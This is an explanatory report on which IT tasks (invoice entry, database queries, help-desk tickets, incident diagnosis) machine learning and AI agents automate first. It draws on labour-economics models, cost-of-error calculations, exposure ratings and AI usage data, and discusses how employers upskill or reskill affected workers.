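# Which IT Tasks Machine Learning Automates First, and How Employers Retrain Workers

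## The three kinds of work and how machines do them

Much of the everyday work on an organisation's computer systems is data entry, data analysis or troubleshooting. Data entry means reading information from a source, such as a paper invoice, and putting it into the right fields of a computer system. Data analysis means turning a question into queries and calculations on stored data, and interpreting the result. Troubleshooting means finding out why a device, account, program or network fails, and fixing it. Employers have automated parts of all three for decades, at first with programs that follow instructions a person wrote. In machine learning, a program instead learns patterns from examples. Most of the newest tools build on language models, which are machine-learning systems that developers train on huge amounts of text. These models can handle both ordinary language and computer code.

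Researchers who study automation distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as keying an invoice or resetting a password, and a job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Machines take over individual tasks, so an average across whole jobs can hide which tasks a machine can do. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026), a study of IT operations in finance, makes this criticism of the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could automate 60–70% of employees' time in knowledge work. The figure covers some tasks that a machine can do almost entirely and others that it can barely start.

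### Who does the work

A data entry keyer's central task is to copy the contents of source documents, such as cancelled cheques, sales reports or bills, into set fields with a keyboard or scanner, according to O*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 43-9021.00*, part of a US government database of occupations. Keyers also sort and check material before they enter it, and compare finished entries with the source or key the same data twice to find mistakes, according to My Next Move's *Data Entry Keyers*, a government careers page. Employment agencies employed the most keyers in May 2023, followed by data-processing and web-hosting firms and then accounting and payroll offices, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

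Many workers who aren't keyers also enter data. O*NET OnLine lists 35 other occupations with tasks similar to the keyer's checking of entries against documents. Bank tellers, bookkeepers and insurance claims clerks are near the top of the list, which also includes pharmacy technicians and meter readers who type consumption figures into handheld computers.

An analyst usually starts with someone else's question, often a vague one, and must find the relevant data, write the query or formula, and explain the answer. The Office of Management and Budget (2017), in the official definitions of US occupations, describes data scientists as people who use programming languages and visualisation software to turn raw data into meaningful information, and who interpret and report the results. Statisticians and operations research analysts, who build models to inform management decisions, do related work.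 Statistical assistants, who are paid less, enter survey answers and then run calculations on them, so they do both data entry and analysis.

Computer user support specialists, better known as help-desk technicians, mainly troubleshoot. They diagnose a problem from a user's description, guide the user through the fix and record what happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Support Specialists* gives examples such as restoring a home internet connection and teaching hospital staff to use a health-records program. Most of this work arrives as tickets, which are recorded requests for help or reports of a fault. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) describes the routine in about 2021, when a user filed a ticket, someone on the IT team eventually picked it up and fixed the problem, and the next ticket followed.

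Larger help desks sort tickets into tiers. Tier 1 support takes every request first and uses written instructions to resolve the common ones, such as forgotten passwords, new software and printers that will not print. It passes the rest to tier 2 technicians, who have deeper knowledge and wider access to the systems. They pass what they cannot resolve to tier 3, the engineers who build or run the system. Companies divide the tiers differently. The task list in O*NET OnLine's *Computer User Support Specialists* includes similar referrals, with support staff sending major faults and defective products to vendors or other technicians. It also includes many tasks that no chatbot can do, such as installing cables and repairing equipment.

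An incident is a failure or slowdown of a running IT service, such as an online shop's payment page that stops responding. Some incidents are discovered before any user complains. Network and systems administrators usually handle them. Under the Office of Management and Budget's definition, these administrators monitor systems, review logs and check that scheduled jobs such as backups have finished. They look for the root cause, which is the fault that produced the incident.

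The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides these workers between two groups. *Office and Administrative Support Occupations* covers data entry keyers and statistical assistants, along with secretaries and mail clerks. *Computer and Mathematical Occupations* covers user support specialists, database administrators and data scientists. "IT task" is therefore a wider category than "IT job". A count of computing jobs leaves out all data entry keyers, as well as tellers who spend part of the day entering data, so a rise or fall in computing employment does not show what happened to data entry. The count also covers only part of data analysis, because it includes data scientists but not statistical assistants.

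### Rules, classifiers and agents

The oldest way to automate any of this is a fixed rule, such as sending a ticket to the accounts team if its subject line contains "password". A script combines many such instructions. Robotic process automation (RPA) is scripting for office software. *ProAgent* (2023), a paper on adding language models to RPA, describes it as software robots that either call a program's interface directly or simulate a user's actions on the screen. The second method lets a company automate an old program without changing it, because the robot repeats the clicks and keystrokes an employee would make.

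A script does the same thing every time, which is useful in bookkeeping, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. Even a routine job can require anticipating many cases. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) describe a script they wrote to fetch breast-scan reports for a doctor's patients from a laboratory's web portal. The portal listed unwanted pre-operative letters under names similar to those of the reports, so the script had to open each document and search its text for phrases that identified its type. It had four methods of saving the file, to try in order. One of them picked the largest frame on the page, which was sometimes the wrong one, so the researchers had to trace the error through the logs and rewrite the rule.

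A trained classifier uses a rule that a computer fits to labelled examples, instead of one written by hand. After training on thousands of old tickets, each marked with the team that solved it, a classifier can route new tickets even when users describe their problems in words that no rule-writer thought of. It outputs a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability attached. Whenever the material changes, it needs new examples. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on computer-generated Spanish electricity bills. Researchers turned each bill into text and trained a classifier to label the middle word of every eleven-word stretch. About 92% of its labels were correct on bill layouts from the training data, compared with 67% on unfamiliar layouts.

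A general-purpose language model needs much less preparation. The user describes the wanted fields in words, perhaps with an example or two, and the model can find the amount due anywhere on the page from the meaning of the surrounding text. The same model can also draft a reply or write a database query, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot do.

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A surrounding program gives the model the goal and the current state of the screen, the model produces an action such as "click Search", and the program carries it out and returns the new state of the screen. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Unlike a script, an agent does not need anyone to write out the steps beforehand, so it may take different steps the next time it does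 the same task.

Schulz and colleagues built an agent for the same laboratory portal. It received a patient's name, the login details and instructions in English, and chose its clicks from what it found on the page. Ordinary code still recognised duplicates and saved the files. The agent took about 207 seconds per patient, compared with 16 for the script. Each report cost 19 cents with the agent and 3 cents with the script, which was also slightly more accurate. But the portal's layout never changed during the experiment, so the results don't show how well the agent adapts to changes, which is why people want agents. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, was also small and cheap, and newer models had overtaken it by the time the paper appeared.

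*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) came closer to testing adaptability. One of its tasks was to copy rows from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change places after every round. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, found the right fields wherever they moved, but the application froze before the agent finished the job. An RPA script completed all ten of its runs. A rule-based script can therefore handle moving fields, presumably as long as it can identify a field by something other than its position.

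The larger difference was in preparation time. For a task that involved reading four invoices and recording their details, the script took about four hours to build, and the agent's instructions took about 15 minutes to write. Průcha and colleagues timed each only once, and two of the four hours were spent learning the character-recognition tool and correcting a formatting mistake. Once running, the script took 20 seconds and the agent more than 200. On these figures, a script is worth building for a task that recurs thousands of times in the same form, while an agent makes sense for the many occasional office jobs that nobody would spend an afternoon scripting.

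Companies can combine fixed workflows with language-model agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the makers of older workflow and RPA platforms have added building blocks that call such an agent. A fixed workflow might start whenever an e-mail arrives, send the message to an agent that summarises it and picks the responsible employee, and then continue with its fixed steps.

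### From document to database

A scanned invoice is a grid of coloured dots to a computer, so optical character recognition first converts the shapes into letters and digits and records where each one is. Extraction software then has to identify "1,240.00" as the total due and not a subtotal. Older template systems took whatever was in a certain box, so they failed when a supplier moved the box. Formats vary too. In the bills that Gómez and Sánchez used, the same date could appear in words, with slashes or with full stops. In the older process, a digit that the recognition software misread stayed wrong to the end. Some newer models avoid this by going from the image to the fields in a single step.

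Many capture systems then attach a confidence score to each field, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the value is correct. Microsoft explains in the documentation for its Document Intelligence service that a score of 0.95 means the value is likely to be right 19 times out of 20, and that customers can use the score to accept a field automatically or flag it for a person. The customer picks the threshold, and an employee compares the fields that score below it with the scan.

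The threshold determines how much human work remains. If an invoice has ten fields, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole invoice is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get 95% of invoices entirely right, each field needs a chance of about 0.995. A company that wants invoices without errors must therefore set a strict threshold and send more fields to its staff. This works only if the software's confidence scores are accurate. If they are too high, wrong values pass the threshold without review.

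Finally, the software posts the accepted values to the accounting system, through a programming interface if there is one and otherwise through an RPA robot that fills in the form. Simple rules can catch errors at this point by checking that the line items add up to the total or that the supplier has not already sent an invoice with the same number.

The keyer in such an office handles what the machine could not, and better models leave less for the keyer to do. This arrangement is much older than language models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007) reported in *Data Entry and Information Processing Workers* that keyers who worked with character recognition often entered only the data that the machines failed to recognise.

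### From question to chart

Most business data sit in databases, which accept questions only in a formal language, usually SQL. Say a manager asks how many password resets each office needed in October. A language model receives the question together with a description of the database: the names of the tables and columns, and ideally a note of what each one holds. It then writes a query such as this:

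```sql
SELECT office, COUNT(*) AS resets
FROM tickets
WHERE category = 'password reset'
  AND opened >= '2026-10-01'
  AND opened < '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY office;
```

The database runs the query and returns a small table. If the query contains a syntax error or names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message, which an agent can use to correct the query and try again. Once the query works, the model writes a few more lines of code to chart the result and adds a paragraph explaining what the chart means.

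Fixed rules are useful here too. A dashboard runs saved queries on a schedule, and it is fast and dependable for questions that somebody foresaw. A classifier can match a manager's question to the nearest saved report. A language model can write a new query, which neither of these can do. An agent can also look through the tables, run trial queries and follow up an odd result.

Employers should worry most about errors that produce no error message. The query above counts tickets by the date users opened them, but the manager may have meant the date staff closed them. If the help desk files a new ticket whenever a problem comes back, some resets are counted twice. In both cases, the database still returns a normal-looking table. Someone who keys an invoice can check the entry against the paper, but an analyst has no such document and must know the data well enough to notice that a figure looks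 wrong. Interpreting the result may also depend on facts that aren't in any table. For example, one office may show three times as many resets as the others because its staff all had to change their passwords that month.

### From ticket to fix

An employee writes to the help desk, "Locked out of payroll since this morning, need it by noon." The ticketing system first classifies the message as a fairly urgent access problem in the payroll program. It then searches the company's support articles for the relevant instructions and passes them to the language model along with the ticket, so that the answer is based on the company's own procedure rather than on what the model learned in training. Next, the system confirms the employee's identity, checks the account, finds that it locked after several wrong passwords, and unlocks it. If any step fails, or if the company's rules require a person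 to take the action, the system escalates the ticket to a technician with a summary of what it has tried.

Each generation of tools handled more of this process. Keyword rules could route a ticket or send back a link. Trained classifiers routed tickets more reliably but still left the repair to someone else. Ward describes basic chatbots as many companies' first use of AI in support, followed later by agents that plan and carry out a fix. Whether an agent can act or only advise depends on its permissions as much as on the model. An agent needs access to the account directory to unlock an account rather than just explain how, but with that access it could also unlock one for an impostor.

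BizTech's *Autonomous Service* (2026) reports that service desks with AI already classify tickets and set up software for employees, and it expects the newest tools to take over much of the password resetting soon. Chirag Mehta, a Constellation Research analyst interviewed by the magazine, thinks such systems suit frequent, bounded requests with well-documented procedures and can handle level 1 (tier 1) support. He does not think they are ready for ambiguous or high-risk problems. He also points out that many tickets that look routine depend on the employee's device, history and access rights. A system therefore has to recognise when to escalate a ticket, or it will apply the usual fix to an unusual case.

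### From alert to repair

The machine has less to work with in an incident, because there may be no description of the trouble from a user and often no article with the answer. An incident usually starts with an alert, which monitoring software sends when a measurement crosses a limit, such as when the payment page takes more than two seconds to load. Engineers then check logs, the time-stamped records that programs write as they run, and traces, which follow a single customer's request from one program to the next and show how long each stage took.

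For the slow payment page, the logs might contain thousands of time-out errors from the payment program, which are a symptom. The traces show that the program spends nearly all its time waiting for a database. Possible causes include a failing disk, a surge of customers and a recent change to the software. The disk is healthy and traffic is normal, but somebody released a new version twenty minutes before the alert, and it contains a query that searches an entire table, whereas the old query used an index. To test the diagnosis, the engineers restore the old version and watch whether the page recovers. Restarting the payment program might have cleared the errors for a few minutes without fixing the root cause.

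Fixed rules can raise the alert and restart a program that has stopped. Classifiers and other statistical models can learn what normal traffic looks like at each hour of the week, and group hundreds of alerts that stem from one fault. The industry calls this AIOps. BizTech reports that ServiceNow, which makes service-desk software, wants such systems to detect anomalies, connect related events and start repairs on their own. An agent can also take on diagnosis, which used to be entirely human work. It can choose which log to search next, propose a cause and look for evidence against it. Mehta still regards human judgement as critical in major incidents. One reason for caution is that a wrong repair can take down a payment page that was only slow.

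### Automation, augmentation and training

Automation, in the narrow sense that contrasts with augmentation, means that a machine does the task and a person at most checks the result. In augmentation, a person does the task with the machine's help. The same software can be used for either. A service desk system that unlocks an account by itself is automating the task, while a technician who asks a language model for likely causes of a fault and then investigates is using it for augmentation. A capture system with a confidence threshold automates the entry of some fields and leaves the others to an employee, often on the same invoice.

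How much automating a task affects a worker depends on the rest of the job. The O*NET OnLine profile of user support specialists lists 16 tasks, including answering questions, inspecting equipment and training colleagues. Software that answers the simplest questions leaves most of those tasks to the worker. Nearly all of a data entry keyer's tasks involve entering or checking data. If a machine enters the data, the employer needs fewer people to check it, and the job includes little other work for them to do.

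Employers who want to keep such workers can upskill or reskill them. Upskilling prepares workers to do their current job in a new way. For example, a keyer might learn to review the fields that a capture system has flagged, or a help-desk technician might learn to write the support articles that an agent retrieves. Reskilling prepares workers for a different job. A keyer needs further training to become a help-desk technician. In 2007, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that keyers mostly learned their work on the job in a short time, often straight out of high school. According to the Bureau, user support jobs typically require some college courses, or a high school diploma with IT certifications, along with technical knowledge and patience with frustrated people.

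## What economic theory predicts about the order of automation

### Rules that someone can write down

Before machine learning spread, economists mostly explained which tasks computers took over by whether anyone could write down the steps. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They hypothesized that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving a new problem or persuading a customer. A task can be easy for people and still be nonroutine. Almost any adult can read a scrawled cheque, but nobody in 2003 could state the rules for it, so Autor and colleagues classed it as nonroutine. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and economists call this difficulty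 Polanyi's paradox.

The hypothesis does not predict the order in which data entry, data analysis and troubleshooting will be automated, because each includes both routine and non-routine tasks. The routine tasks follow fixed steps, such as copying a typed account number into a set field, running a sales report every Monday or unlocking a user's account. The non-routine tasks include reading a doctor's handwriting, explaining why sales fell and diagnosing a faulty payment page, which can fail in more ways than anyone can list in advance.

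Autor and colleagues put the idea into a small model of production:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together because a computer can replace a routine worker. Employers will therefore pay no more for routine labour than for the computing that would replace it, and when computing gets 10% cheaper, the routine wage falls by 10%. N multiplies the sum, so more routine output makes each nonroutine worker more valuable. As the nonroutine wage rises relative to the routine wage, some workers switch to nonroutine tasks.

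If this is right, industries with a lot of routine work should have bought the most computers. Autor and colleagues tested this in 140 US industries. On average, an industry whose routine share of work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. But the routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries, so it was a poor predictor of computer use in any one industry.

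The boundary between what software could do and what people had to do was already moving by the early 2000s. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a case study from the Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes cheque processing at Cabot Bank, then one of the 20 largest banks in the country. By 1999, the bank's recognition software could read the amounts on about 57% of cheques, including some handwritten ones, and keyers typed in the rest.

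### Tasks that a machine can learn

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) explain in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* that machine learning gets around Polanyi's paradox because the computer infers the rule from examples. A programmer who cannot say what makes a squiggle a 7 can still collect thousands of squiggles that people have read as 7s. Automating a task then depends on whether examples exist and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

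Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many digital examples, and clear feedback. It should tolerate some errors and not change quickly. It should not require long reasoning from background knowledge, a detailed explanation of each decision, or physical dexterity.

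Invoice entry meets nearly all of these criteria. An accounts office may have years of scanned invoices, along with the values its clerks entered from them, to use as training examples. Old tickets provide similar examples for ticket routing. Data analysis is a mixed case because the only automatic feedback is on whether a query runs. Handling an unusual incident meets few of the criteria, because there may be no earlier case like it and the software may have changed the week before.

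Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's condition about long reasoning is the most outdated. They were writing about the systems of 2017, and agents can now work through many steps and test their own guesses. The conditions on feedback and tolerance for error are less outdated, since they concern how easily an employer can find a mistake and how much harm it does.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored occupations on their suitability for machine learning. They asked online workers to rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the results by occupation. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, a much narrower range than for individual tasks, because most jobs mix suitable tasks with unsuitable ones. Few if any occupations consisted only of suitable tasks. The ratings covered only technical feasibility, not costs, law or firms' willingness to reorganise.

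### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

A different model deals with what happens to pay and employment once machines have taken some tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, which firms divide between people and machines. The total that employers pay in wages is

W × L = Y × s

where W is the wage, L is the amount of labour employed, Y is the value of output and s is the share of that value that goes to workers. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, write s as a function of the fraction of tasks that people do. In the simplest case, where every task accounts for an equal part of costs, s is just that fraction.

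Suppose an economy has 100 such tasks and people do 60 of them, so s is 0.60. If machines take over six of those 60, s falls to 0.54, which is the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so Y rises, and this productivity effect increases the demand for labour in the tasks people still do. Y must grow by about 11% to keep the wage bill where it was. A machine that costs almost as much as the worker it replaces lowers s just as much as a very cheap one, but it will not raise Y enough to make up for the loss.

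New tasks have the opposite effect. If 15 new tasks appear and people do all of them, people do 69 of 115 tasks and s returns to 0.60. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. One example is data science, which US statistical agencies did not recognise as an occupation until 2018, as Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). They add that new kinds of work usually don't go to the people who lost the old kind, so a recovery in s may do little to help a redundant keyer.

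In the model, the effects need not balance. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to US industry data, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### When automating a task pays

To predict the order of automation, one has to look at what a single task costs an employer. A firm that wants to keep its costs down will automate when

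m + v + qD < h + pD

On the left, m is the cost of running the machine on one piece of work, v is the cost of a person's time to check the result, and q is the error rate that remains after the check. On the right, h is the labour cost of doing the work by hand and p is the human error rate. D is the average cost of an error. The figures below are invented and assume that a clerk earning $24 an hour takes three minutes to key an invoice and 20 seconds to check the machine's version.

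| | Invoice by hand | Invoice by machine | Incident by hand | Incident by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour or machine | $1.20 | $0.05 | $60 | $5 |
| Checking | none | $0.13 | none | $20 |
| Errors | 2% × $5 = $0.10 | 1% × $5 = $0.05 | 5% × $1,000 = $50 | 10% × $1,000 = $100 |
| Total | $1.30 | $0.23 | $110 | $125 |

The machine has a large advantage on the invoice. It would lose that advantage only if its error rate exceeded 22%, or if checking took three minutes, as long as keying does.

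On the incident the machine saves $55 of labour and still loses. Cheaper computing would not help, because even a free machine would leave the total at $120. A lower error rate would: below 8.5%, the machine becomes the cheaper choice. So would a smaller cost of failure. When the machine makes more errors than a person, the two options cost the same at

D = (h − m − v) / (q − p)

which here is $35 / 0.05, or $700. The same agent with the same error rate is worth using on a fault in the staff canteen's menu page but not on one in the payment page. A firm could also cut the checking from $20 to less than $5, but then more errors would probably get through.

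Whether a firm automates a data analysis task depends partly on how much a wrong answer would cost. Suppose an analyst takes an hour, at $40, to answer a question from the company database and gets it wrong 5% of the time. If a language model answers it for $1 and the analyst spends 15 minutes checking, the total cost is $11, but 10% of the answers are still wrong. Automation then saves $29 per question, which is worthwhile only if an error costs less than $580. A firm with these costs would automate a count of last month's office visitors, but not the sales forecast behind a large order of stock.

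Checking takes time, and it also creates rework, because a person has to redo the whole task when a check finds an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this rework in its cost formula. Suppose the machine gets 5% of invoices wrong and the check catches four-fifths of those errors. Rekeying adds only about five cents per invoice processed. If the agent misdiagnoses 30% of incidents and the check catches two-thirds of those errors, rework adds $12 per incident and the gap widens to $27.

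Some errors also stay hidden for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore makes the cost of verification depend on how long it takes to find out whether the work is correct, which is milliseconds for code that will not compile. After someone repairs a payment page, it is clear within minutes whether the repair worked. A wrong sales forecast may go unnoticed for months while managers base further decisions on it. By this argument, some analysis is harder to hand over to a machine than some troubleshooting, even though the analysis is easier for the machine to produce.

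A firm can also have a person and a machine share the work. Suppose an agent gathers the logs for $5, the engineer's labour falls from $60 to $40, and the error rate stays at 5%. The incident then costs $95, which is less than either option in the table, so a firm with these costs would choose augmentation.

### Why jobs need not shrink in proportion

Cabot's software read more than half of the cheque amounts, but the number of workers per million cheques fell by only 21%, from 67 to 53. People still removed staples, keyed what the software could not read and traced deposits that did not balance. These remaining tasks explain part of the gap between the share of amounts read by software and the reduction in workers. Two further arguments concern how tasks fit together within a job.

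*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which overall quality is the product of the quality of each task. The idea comes from a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, and the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a technician records a problem, diagnoses it and applies the fix, and does each step properly 90% of the time. All three steps go well in about 73% of cases. If software takes over the recording and the fixing at 99% quality, the success rate rises to 88%. Each extra percentage point of quality in the diagnosis then adds 0.98 points to overall success, up from 0.81 before. The technician also has more time to diagnose, and if that raises the quality of the diagnosis to 95%, overall success reaches 93%.

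The technician's remaining task has become more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise as a result. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up a job's automatable tasks as if they were separate, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Their model also implies that firms may automate in jumps, since automating one task changes the return on automating the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of tasks matters as well as their number. If software does two neighbouring steps, a person may need to check only the final result, but if a person does a step between two automated ones, the work has to be handed over twice.

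This model fits help-desk technicians fairly well, because they can work on difficult tickets in the hours that password resets used to take. It does not fit data-entry keyers, because one invoice hardly affects the next, even though the fields within an invoice depend on one another, since one wrong digit can spoil the payment. Keyers therefore spend the time they save on more invoices, if there are any, and the only bottleneck left is checking the entries.

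Gupta and Kumar doubt that human bottlenecks will last, because an agent also does the coordinating that earlier forecasts left to people. In their hypothetical example, bookkeeping agents work at 80% of human quality, one reviewer catches the errors of fifty agents, and the employer eliminates the bookkeepers' jobs. This outcome depends on v, the cost of checking, because one person can supervise fifty agents only if most of their mistakes are quick to spot.

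Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) argues that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks machines take over. In its model, workers must be able to do every remaining task in their job, so the hardest of these determines who qualifies. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes more specialised, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay.

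Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by the rare, specialised words in task descriptions. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Their number grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The growth of online shopping also created warehouse jobs, but higher demand alone would normally have raised pay. The evidence is less clear for accounting clerks, and Autor and Thompson accept that employers may have needed fewer of them once each could do more.

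The same task can count as hard in one job and easy in another. Fast, accurate typing is a data entry keyer's main skill, so a machine that does it opens the job to more people and should lower the pay. For a bookkeeper, data entry is a chore that takes time from more skilled work, so losing it should raise the pay. The model also predicts more jobs for keyers, but this is probably wrong, because Autor and Thompson found that occupations shrink when they lose tasks, hard or easy, and keyers would lose nearly all of theirs.

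A technician's prospects under automation depend on their support tier. When software resets passwords, a tier 2 technician is interrupted less often and still does the diagnostic work. A tier 1 technician's expertise may consist largely of knowing the standard fixes. If a language model supplies those fixes, an employer can hire someone with less training for the same job.

Managers also influence the result through how they divide work into jobs. At Cabot, operators of the old cheque machines had prepared the cheques, keyed the amounts and corrected the errors. With the new software, the bank split these tasks into separate jobs. The Boston Fed reports that staff who only prepared cheques earned $9.51 an hour, about 5% less than the old operators, while those who traced errors earned $11, about 10% more. The fastest keyers earned the most, at $13.50. Keying was still valuable because the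 software left more than 40% of the amounts to people.

### The predicted order

Economic theory predicts that entering printed, standard documents, sorting tickets and running saved reports will be among the first tasks automated. Scripts had already taken over the most rule-bound of these tasks, so machine learning's first gains should come in slightly less regular work, on invoices with unfamiliar layouts and tickets in users' own words. One-off database questions for internal use and faults with a documented fix should come next. Major incidents, analysis behind expensive decisions and physical repairs should come last. All three kinds of work therefore include tasks that should be automated early, although data entry has the most. Account unlocking is a possible exception because, although the procedure is simple, a firm may lose far more by letting in an impostor than by keying an invoice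 wrongly.

Much of this depends on D, the cost of an error, which theory cannot supply. Researchers can measure a system's error rate by testing it, but the cost of an error differs between firms and even between tickets. Firms record few of these costs as error costs in their accounts. In the worked example, lowering D from $1,000 to $600 was enough to reverse the decision.

The theory also usually leaves out the speed of change. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in the research review *AI and jobs* that most models compare the economy before and after a change and skip the years between, when displaced workers may be unemployed or lack the skills for the vacancies. The cost condition omits the expense of getting started. Adopting AI often requires new management skills and redesigned processes, according to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026). In Cabot's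 department for problem cheques, staff fell from 650 to 470, and two-thirds of the reduction came from reorganising the work by customer account. The bank could have done this years before it bought the software, but its managers were busy absorbing other banks.

Theory also can't predict how much more work people will want done once it gets cheaper. In the invoice example, human time falls from 180 seconds to 20, so a firm would need nine times as many invoices to keep all its clerks busy, and cheaper keying alone won't bring them in. Managers might well ask nine times as many questions of their data if each answer cost a few dollars, which makes employment in analysis harder to predict. Cabot's daily cheque volume nearly tripled in a decade, and its cheque-processing department shed jobs without layoffs. But most of that growth came from buying smaller banks, so customers may not have been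 writing more cheques.

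## Exposure ratings and records of AI use

Economic theory predicts which tasks will be automated first, but not how much of each job AI can already do or how often people use it for that work. Researchers have estimated how much AI can do by rating individual tasks, and how often people use it by studying logs of conversations with AI systems. Both approaches produce exposure scores. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure doesn't predict job loss, because one employer may use the time saved to get more done while another cuts staff in a job with the same score.

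### Rating what a language model could do

The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. It rates each task in the O*NET database by whether a language model could at least double a worker's speed. Experts on language models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), the raters had to imagine a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. A task scores 1 if such a model could double the speed by itself, 0.5 if it would also need other software, for instance to look things up or process images, and 0 otherwise. On this scale, answering a common support question in writing would presumably score 1, entering data from a scanned invoice 0.5, and replacing a cable 0.

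A job's exposure score depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that need other software. Eloundou and colleagues published versions that give these tasks no weight, half weight and full weight. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four need other software and two score 0 because they are out of reach. Its exposure is then 40%, 60% or 80%. The choice matters a lot for data entry and troubleshooting, because a model can do little of either without a connection to the scanner, the account directory or the logs. Today's capture systems and agents come with such connections, so the full-weight version is probably the closest to what machines can do now. Some of the 0 scores are likely to be out of date as well.

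These ratings hardly distinguish office work from computing. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, estimate that on average 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs are exposed, and 90% in office and administrative jobs. But the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which combines surveys of workers with AI predictions, ranks data entry clerks highest. This matches the order that economic theory predicts, but it is weak confirmation because the people who rate tasks may share economists' belief that routine work is automated first.

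### The government's four categories

In 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) rated US occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* lists the five outside sources BLS used. Three are theoretical: Eloundou's ratings, a similar set that the model GPT-3.5 Turbo produced for Eisfeldt and colleagues, and an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft, draw on records of actual AI use.

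The five sources use different scales, so BLS first replaced each score with a percentile rank, which is the share of occupations that score lower. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.60 would get 0.90 for theory and 0.70 for use. BLS then used an algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Some sources did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other data.

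TechInformed reports that the top category contains 206 of 831 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS expects employment to fall for customer service representatives and grow for web developers. The category is too broad to show whether data entry, data analysis or troubleshooting will be automated first. The categories also rank occupations only relative to one another, so they would stay the same if AI became able to do twice as much of every job.

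The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou's scoring scheme, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible, so a mistake in the original ratings could affect three of the five. BLS warns that its theoretical sources are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. It also warns that none of the five accounts for how the tasks within a job depend on one another, which is the problem Gans and Goldfarb raised about adding up tasks.

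### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic has published its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, since early 2025. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chat conversations and a million records of requests that business customers' software sent to Claude through a programming interface, all from one week in November 2025. Claude analysed the anonymised records, and the reports match them to O*NET tasks.

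*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes automation from augmentation. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little discussion or only gives feedback until the result is right, and as augmentative if the user wants to learn something, works on the task with Claude or asks for comments on finished work. In August 2025, 77% of business use was automated, compared with about half of chat use. By November, the automated share of chat had fallen to 45%. Anthropic thinks new features for creating files and customising workflows may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude.

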